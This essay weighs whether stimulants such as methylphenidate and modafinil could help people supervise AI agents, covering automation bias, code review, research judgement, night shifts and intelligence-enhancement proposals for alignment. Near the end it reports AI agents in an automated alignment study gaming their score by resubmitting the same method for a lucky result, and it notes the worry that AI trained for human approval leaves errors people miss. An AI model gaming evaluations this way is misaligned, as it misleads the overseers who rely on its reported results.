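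*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the agents' output and counting how many the reviewers catch. It also recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the output passes, and says employers should reward careful checking instead of the volume of work approved. Planted errors might also improve reviewers' attention if they are told how they did. Al-Shargie and colleagues describe experiments in which people monitored more accurately when they got feedback on their hits and false alarms, and remained more accurate after the feedback stopped.

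Researchers could also use planted errors to test a drug, by having each reviewer take the drug one day and a placebo another. If scores on the two days correlated at 0.70, a test with about 27 reviewers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.42 standard deviations. Caffeine would be the easiest drug to start with, because many reviewers already drink coffee at work.

### Accepting a machine's wrong answer

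Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it against other information. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) note that experts show it too, and that telling people they are accountable doesn't reduce it.

In one experiment, 100 young adults worked through a simulated battlefield task. On each trial, they had ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and the right friendly unit to engage it. A computer recommended an answer, and they could click a button to see the distances behind the recommendation. They were right about 83% of the time without the computer's advice, and about 89% of the time with advice that was correct 80% of the time. So an imperfect aid can improve results overall, even though people sometimes follow its wrong advice.

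The researchers had chosen the participants by their genes. Half had variants of the DBH gene that probably leave more dopamine relative to noradrenaline in the brain. This half checked the recommendations more often than the others and made fewer mistakes when the advice was wrong. The published statistics imply an SMD of about 0.73 on those trials, and an accuracy gap of 11 or 12 percentage points.

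Nobody in the experiment took a drug, so it doesn't show that a drug that raises dopamine would protect supervisors from automation bias. Methylphenidate and amphetamine raise noradrenaline as well as dopamine, so they wouldn't reproduce the same balance between the two. The finding also needs replication, since results for single genes often fail to hold up, as with the COMT gene and working memory.

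How often people accept wrong advice varies a great deal between studies. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a 2023 experiment, people used an aid that was right 87% of the time, and they agreed with it on 71% of the trials when it was wrong. Some would have made the same mistake without the aid, so automation bias doesn't account for all of the 71%. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of undersea threat detection, people accepted only about 25% of the wrong cues and ignored about 20% of the right ones.

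In the undersea study, people's trust in the aid fell as they grew tired, so tired supervisors don't necessarily trust machines too much. This makes it hard to predict what a drug that relieved their tiredness would do. A stimulant could make people more willing to click the button and check, or make them feel sharp enough to skip the check. Nobody seems to have tested either.

A good explanation of how the aid works may help more than a drug. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reported in 2025 that people performed substantially better when the instructions described simple features of the aid's algorithm. Showing them how confident the aid was on each trial did not help. People's trust in the aid only modestly predicted how often they followed it, so an employer can't learn much about automation bias by asking reviewers whether they trust the AI.

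### Checking code and arguments

A reviewer who checks a long program has to understand it, guess where it might go wrong and test the guess. The evidence on whether drugs help with this kind of thinking is discouraging, since stimulants did not detectably improve people's scores on logic puzzles or on exam questions that required inference.

The knapsack and chess trials are probably more informative, because people could choose how long to think, and in both trials they thought for longer on methylphenidate. A code reviewer might also take longer on the drug. That could help a reviewer who normally skims each file to catch more bugs, but a reviewer who has already run out of ideas would mostly reread the same lines.

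These trials are only partly comparable to supervising AI, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. If someone proposes a set of items for the knapsack, anyone can add up the weights and see whether they fit. But proving that no better set exists may be as hard as solving the problem from scratch. Similarly, one failed test shows that a program has a bug, but passing many tests doesn't show that it is safe. A stimulant seems most likely to help with long lists of routine checks that people know how to do but find boring.

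Methylphenidate might also help a reviewer remember an unfamiliar program the next day, since its best results have been in delayed recall. This is a guess based on tests with word lists, and a reviewer can usually look the code up again.

### Judging research

Supervisors also have to decide which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research, and also showed how hard the choice is for people.

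Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes to score each proposal and another four to discuss it.

Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, barely more than a coin toss would. This doesn't mean their judgement was worthless. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every researcher picks it with probability *p*, and that they make their mistakes independently. Then

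agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 53% implies that *p*, the chance that a researcher is right, is about 62%. On the same assumptions, a majority vote of three researchers would be right 68% of the time, and a vote of five 72%. Voting would help less if the researchers shared blind spots, as people with similar training often do.

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. The filter kept only the preferences about which researchers felt strongly confident, fewer than one in five. Without it, agreement after the discussion was 49%, slightly lower than before. So discussion may mainly have helped people recognise which of their judgements were reliable.

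The final benchmark has 92 pairs with a clear difference in score. Researchers agreed with its labels about 77% of the time, and the best AI model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With this few pairs, the model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. The labels are only researchers' preferences, so they don't show which projects would have succeeded.

Some of the disagreements arose because a researcher had misread a proposal, and a drug that made readers more alert might reduce such mistakes. Others arose because researchers had different views on whether a technique would work. Settling those takes knowledge of the field, and the few trials of planning and decision-making found no clear benefit from stimulants.

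Judgement is the hardest part of supervision to hand over to AI, because people are still clearly better at it, and it is also the part for which the drug evidence is weakest. In 2026 the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

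### Deciding when to intervene

Suppose stopping an agent wastes one hour of work and letting it fail wastes 50. If stopping always prevents the failure, it saves time on average whenever the chance of failure is above 1/50, or 2%. A supervisor who estimates the chance at 1% when it is really 5% will let the agent run, however quickly they react.

People supervising AI need to know how far to trust their own judgement, so it is a concern that high doses of modafinil seem to make sleepless people overconfident. But the tired doctors who took modafinil made less impulsive decisions than those on placebo.

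Intervening may also depend on inhibitory control. Someone who has clicked "approve" a hundred times has to hold back the next click when something looks wrong. Methylphenidate and amphetamine seem to improve this ability slightly, but in laboratory tests people are given a clear signal to hold back. Supervisors also have to work out when to hold back, which is usually harder than doing it.

An organisation can avoid some of these decisions by making rules in advance, such as requiring an agent to always pause before it deletes data. The supervisor then doesn't have to estimate a probability at the end of a long shift.

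### A drug or a second reviewer

Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between reviewers. If methylphenidate's effect on sustained attention, 0.42 standard deviations, carried over fully to catching errors, it would raise the average by 0.42 × 10, or about 4 points, to 74%. The confidence interval for that effect gives a range from 72% to a little over 76%.

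Suppose a second reviewer checks the same work and neither reviewer takes the drug. If they miss errors independently, they both miss the same 9% of errors (0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch 91%. If both took the drug, they would catch about 93%.

The 74% is probably too high. It assumes that finding errors in AI output is like the laboratory tests, that the benefit lasts through the working day, and that the drug does not cost anyone sleep. The 91% is probably too high as well, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy, so that each reviewer catches 95% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 45%. One reviewer still catches 70% on average, but two catch only 85%:

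| | One reviewer | One reviewer on the drug | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses are independent | 70% | 74% | 91% |
| Half the errors are easy, half hard | 70% | 74% | 85% |
| Both always miss the same errors | 70% | 74% | 70% |

The second reviewer does better than the drug unless the two reviewers' misses have a correlation above about 0.8. Two people with the same training who both see the AI's confident explanation first might come close to that correlation. Giving them different instructions, or hiding the AI's explanation from one of them, should lower it.

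This comparison favours the second reviewer in one respect, because adding one doubles the hours of work. If an organisation can't hire anyone and has its staff check everything twice, they will get through only half the output. It is fairer to compare the drug with the extra reviewing time needed to match its effect. When misses are independent, a second check raises the share of errors caught by 21 percentage points in the work it covers, so double-checking a random fifth of the output adds about 4 points overall. On these assumptions, the drug is worth about as much as 20% more reviewing time. With the mix of easy and hard errors, the figure is nearly 30%.

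That would be useful if it were real and had no side effects, and an organisation short of experts might find it attractive. But staffing can grow by much more than that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, through hiring and because existing researchers moved to the work. That figure covers research rather than output review, and experts are harder to find than drugs. Still, reviewers could use the same extra hours more effectively by double-checking only the riskiest fifth of the output instead of a random fifth.

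Two reviewers also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5% of sound work, together they flag nearly 10%, and someone has to check all of it. The standardized mean difference (SMD) for the drug doesn't show how it would affect false alarms. A trial with planted errors should count those too.

### How quickly AI progress would overtake the gain

METR measures AI progress with the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It expresses that length as the time a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time they take to grow by a factor *g* is

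time = 3.6 months × log₂(*g*)

The time horizon grows by 10% in about two weeks. If a drug let supervisors handle tasks that are 10% longer, and the demands of supervision grew in step with the time horizon, AI progress would match the gain in that time.

The same calculation applies to any single improvement, though. Doubling what supervisors can handle would let them keep up for only 3.6 more months. If the demands grow this fast, supervisors need methods that improve along with AI, such as using AI models to do part of the checking, and also taking a drug would make little difference.

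But the demands may not grow this fast. METR (2026) points out that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work independently, and models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. Longer tasks don't always take longer to check. A program that would take a person 20 hours to write may come with tests that run in a minute.

The estimates are imprecise too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over 20. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from OpenAI and Google show much slower growth on the messier tasks of real work. But even if the doubling time were a year, AI progress would match a 10% gain within about seven weeks.

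Supervision could also become more demanding because people use AI more. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% from September to October 2026. Spending is only a rough guide to how much output needs checking, and one month of growth doesn't establish a trend. But if the amount to check grew at that rate, it would cancel out a 10% gain in reviewing speed in less than a week.

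### Night shifts and emergencies

Drugs would probably help most when a supervisor has to work through the night, because stimulants restore lost alertness much better than they enhance normal alertness. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors when rested but only 60% after a night awake. A drug that restored two thirds of the loss would bring that back to about 67%, a gain of about 7 points, compared with 4 in the rested example. These figures are invented. Stimulants may also restore reaction speed more fully than the ability to find errors.

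Military experience gives some support. *Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety*, a 2025 review, describes a deployment in which crews reported positive effects from modafinil on 95% of flights, and side effects interfered with duty in only one case. Reports like these can't show how much of the benefit came from the drug rather than from the crews' expectations.

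An emergency may also keep people alert without a drug. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues note that stimulants have improved performance more in flight simulators than in real flights, possibly because real flying is more demanding and makes pilots more alert anyway. A supervisor who has just seen an AI system do something alarming is unlikely to be drowsy for the next few minutes. A stimulant would matter more several hours later, when the supervisor is still working but no longer alarmed.

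Modafinil acts too slowly to help with a sudden decision, so it suits an incident that will clearly last all night. If the incident continues for several days, the drug may keep the supervisor awake when they get a chance to sleep.

*Fatigue in Aviation* treats stimulants as a last resort and considers naps the most useful countermeasure. Supervisors of AI often have better options than pilots, because an organisation with offices in distant time zones can hand a monitoring shift to rested colleagues, and it can sometimes pause the AI system until morning. A stimulant makes most sense when neither is possible and the only person who understands the system has already been awake all night.

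## Proposals to make alignment researchers more intelligent

Some people who fear superintelligent AI want to create researchers far more intelligent than anyone alive today, who could solve the alignment problem. They look mainly to genetics and brain implants, because no known drug comes close to the gain they want. A better argument for drugs is that small gains for millions of people could add up, but that requires a lasting gain in general ability, which the trials have not shown.

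### Why today's researchers might not be enough

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the fullest version of the argument. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who formulated Algernon's law. They expect a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, to kill everyone.

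In their view, alignment is solvable in principle, but researchers are nowhere near a solution and can't reliably tell a real one from one that only looks right. Alchemists had the same problem, but their mistakes did little harm, whereas a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Researchers can't hand the problem to an AI either, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. People one or two steps more intelligent than Einstein or John von Neumann might do better, because they might notice their own biases and stop expecting bad ideas to work.

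The last step is the most doubtful. *If Anyone Builds It* cites Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence, as a sign that such foresight is possible. But Einstein also spent about thirty years on a unified field theory that never worked. People more able than Einstein might know when to give up, but there is nobody to test this on.

### The target of seven standard deviations

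Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the LessWrong writer who restated Algernon's law, wants to create many people whose ability is seven standard deviations above average. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* describes him as a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and concluded that nobody today is smart enough to make AI safe.

Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above the mean would be an IQ of 205, well beyond what IQ tests can measure. If ability follows a bell curve, about one person in 780 billion is at that level, which he rounds to one in a trillion. The expected number among 8 billion people is 0.01. He aims above the best person expected in the current population because he thinks alignment is too hard for anyone in it, and he stops at seven because larger changes carry more risk. He doesn't derive the target from an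 analysis of alignment.

He considers these methods, among others:

| Method | Idea | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Germline engineering | Select or edit the genes of future children | The children take decades to grow up |
| Gene editing in adults | Change genes in living brain cells | Getting the editing tools into enough cells |
| Brain implants | Connect brain areas, or two people's brains, electrically | Implants provide under 10,000 connections, and a large effect may need over a million |
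| Brain emulation | Run a copy of a brain on a computer | Nobody understands the slower processes in neurons |
| Signalling molecules | Switch on groups of genes that change how the brain works | Unknown side effects |

Benson-Tilsen calls the estimates in his summary table "made-up numbers". His optimistic upper limit for gene editing in adults is two or three standard deviations, and he expects germline engineering to work best.

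Germline engineering would rely on polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many gene variants to predict a trait. Current scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ. Benson-Tilsen cautiously uses one ninth, or about 11%. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, or one third, so raising the score by 10 standard deviations should raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. This assumes that the variants cause the differences in IQ and that their effects keep adding up far beyond any combination that exists today.

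Even then, if the parents were average, their children would average 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. The other eight ninths of the variation would remain, so only about one in 20,000 children would reach the target of seven standard deviations. Producing a thousand such people would take about 20 million births. Better scores or more able parents would improve the odds.

### Where drugs fit in

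Benson-Tilsen's overview discusses signalling molecules, its closest proposal to a drug, but does not assess methylphenidate, modafinil or any other existing enhancer. Hormones can switch on large networks of genes, and he hopes a few molecules could do the same for networks that affect thinking. They might, for example, restore some of an adult's childhood capacity to learn. He says he hasn't studied the idea enough to know whether it makes sense, and he warns that some learning periods may end permanently when the brain prunes its long-range connections.

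The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, also omits drugs. The list's section on adults has two entries, one on gene editing and one on brain–computer interfaces.

Even if methylphenidate's gain of 0.43 standard deviations on recall were a gain in general intelligence, it would cover only about 6% of the distance from average to the target. Someone already four standard deviations above average would still need a gain seven times as large. Larger doses are unlikely to provide it, since too much dopamine can impair thinking.

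### A small gain for everyone

Suppose instead that a drug raised everyone's general intelligence by 0.2 standard deviations, or 3 IQ points. Few people would notice the difference in themselves, but the number of exceptionally intelligent people would rise sharply. The table shows the expected numbers in a population of 8 billion, if intelligence follows a bell curve.

| Standard deviations above today's average | People now | People after the gain |
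|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 182 million | 287 million |
| More than 3 | 10.8 million | 20.4 million |
| More than 4 | 253,000 | 579,000 |
| More than 7 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A small gain raises the share of people more than four standard deviations above the mean from about 3.2 to 7.2 per 100,000. This is the strongest case for small gains, because a field that depends on a few exceptional people might get more than twice as many of them.

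However, the people newly above four standard deviations were already at 3.8 or above, and each has improved by only 0.2. Doubling the number of people above four doubles the amount of good research only if those below it contribute nothing. If each extra standard deviation instead doubled a researcher's output, a gain of 0.2 would raise everyone's output by 15%, which would still be valuable.

The trials don't support a gain of this kind. Methylphenidate improved some abilities and had almost no effect on others, although its average effect of 0.21 looks like the right size. Nearly all the trials also measured single doses over a few hours, so they don't show whether a drug would help with research that takes years.

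The calculation also assumes that the most able people gain as much as everyone else. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) suggest in *Cognitive Enhancement* that these people may gain less, because their brains may already work close to their biological optimum. They cite the 2005 trial by Randall and colleagues, in which modafinil helped only volunteers with lower IQs.

Even a slight tendency of this kind would remove the benefit for the most able people. Suppose the average person gains 0.2 standard deviations, and the gain shrinks by 0.05 for each standard deviation above average. Someone four standard deviations above average then gains nothing, and the number of people above that level stays at 3.2 per 100,000. If the gain shrinks by 0.1 instead, people at that level get worse and the number above it falls to about 1.2 per 100,000, although the population's average still rises by 0.2.

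Nobody knows whether real drugs follow either pattern. The evidence that weaker performers gain more is unreliable, and a trial with 30 volunteers would almost never include anyone four standard deviations above average.

### Would small gains add up across society?

Bostrom thinks even a much smaller gain could matter. In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), he imagines a cheap, completely safe drug that improves all-round mental performance by 1%. He estimates that if all of the world's 10 million scientists benefited, science would speed up about as much as if there were 100,000 more scientists.

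This is a good reason to look for such a drug, but existing drugs have side effects. Losing one working day in a hundred to poor sleep would cancel a 1% gain. The benefit also depends on the size of the field. For 1,000 alignment researchers, a 1% gain would equal adding ten people, and a growing field can hire that many.

Bostrom and Sandberg support the argument with data on income. They cite an estimate that each extra IQ point is associated with 2.1% more income for men and 3.6% more for women. At that rate, 3 points would correspond to about 6% more income for men and 11% more for women. They also point to economic models in which lead in drinking water does serious damage by lowering intelligence a few points, and they think a small rise could do a similar amount of good.

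These comparisons involve lasting differences in intelligence. A child with a higher IQ may learn more at school every year and enter a better-paid career, but a tablet that wears off by the evening can't produce those gains. People with higher IQs also differ from other people in family background and health, which affect income.

Some of the income gain may come at other people's expense, as when two colleagues compete for one promotion. Bostrom and Sandberg reply that better thinking also helps people solve problems that affect everyone. This reply is strong for medical research but weaker for AI, where faster progress could be dangerous.

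Benson-Tilsen raises that problem in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists ways human intelligence amplification (HIA) could increase the risk from AI. People who make AI more capable can run many experiments in parallel and improve systems that already partly work. He suggests that alignment researchers first have to understand why many earlier approaches can't work, a task they can't easily split among many people. Increasing the number of somewhat smart people would therefore speed up AI development, but alignment mainly needs extremely smart people.

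If Benson-Tilsen is right, a small gain for everyone is the wrong kind of enhancement for this purpose. He offers this as a possible objection and doesn't fully endorse everything on his list. An organisation could give a drug only to alignment researchers, but it couldn't stop AI developers from taking the same drug.

### Would enhanced people keep good values?

If Anyone Builds It describes humans as "pre-aligned", meaning that even very intelligent people have the same basic social motives as everyone else. A modestly enhanced person would have much the same brain and emotions as before, whereas an AI can imitate human speech without having human motives. The site acknowledges that a small group of enhanced people might seize power. In response, it proposes starting with visibly altruistic people, raising their intelligence slowly and having them work in a well-designed institution.

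Benson-Tilsen considers it impractical and ethically fraught to restrict enhancement to people with good morals, so he assumes it would be open to everyone. Some enhanced people would then work on making AI more powerful, which is interesting and pays well. The site's plan to start with altruists would not protect a society with open access, so the two proposals need different safeguards.

Another worry is that enhancement could make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. His 2025 blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1*, published as tsvibt, replies that wisdom and good judgement are difficult mental tasks, so intelligence should help with them. More intelligent AI developers might also recognise the danger of their work and stop.

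A commenter on the second post doubts this, because millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. That is some evidence that intelligence alone doesn't lead people to the problem. But many of these people may have considered the risk and judged it small, or may think they can do more good elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen also uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed as a way to expose status quo bias. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. Today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so a higher level is probably better.

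Opponents then have to explain why the present level is special, and he offers one possible explanation. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change could weaken society's ability to control dangerous technology. This is a reason for caution about large and rapid gains, but it hardly applies to a drug with a small effect that lasts a few hours.

### Biology against the pace of AI

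A child born today would need 20 years or more to become a researcher. *If Anyone Builds It* says that enhancement can't win a race against AI companies and that enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve alignment. It therefore calls for governments to halt the race to superintelligence first, because without a halt the plan would fail even if enhancement worked.

Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement is worth pursuing even without a secure halt. Suppose that dangerous AI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, and that enhanced people would prevent the disaster if they were ready in time. Having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 then lowers the total risk by

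(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50

This is about 5 percentage points if *h* is 5% a year, and 1 point if it is 10%. Even one point would matter greatly if the disaster is human extinction. But if *h* is 30%, the benefit is less than one in a million, because AI would almost certainly arrive first. The calculation also assumes that enhanced people are certain to succeed.

His better argument for starting early is that a halt only delays the danger, which returns when the halt ends if nobody has used the time to find a lasting solution.

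Methods for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that they would be much faster overall. Scientists don't know what would make an adult brain much more intelligent, and each experiment could take months or years. Stimulants avoid these delays because they already exist and work within hours, but their effect is small.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

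AI systems can already do some alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten measurable faults in small language models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's false belief. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

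For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

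Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. About 2.4% of the agents' attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. But the agents' best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

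In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that an AI can help with alignment without being dangerously intelligent, at least for faults that researchers can measure.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are most concerned about tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one. If developers train AI systems to produce research that humans approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those that people don't notice.

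Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion, but if they all rely on the same faulty assumption, it could be as high as 10%. AI systems that do research are especially likely to share such assumptions if they had the same training, and someone has to work out how much they share.

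There is still a case for creating people with much better judgement, because they would be valuable for these tasks. But the agents' success on measurable faults weakens the case for using drugs to make small gains. An agent in this experiment cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour, so a laboratory that wants 10% more experiments can run more agents.
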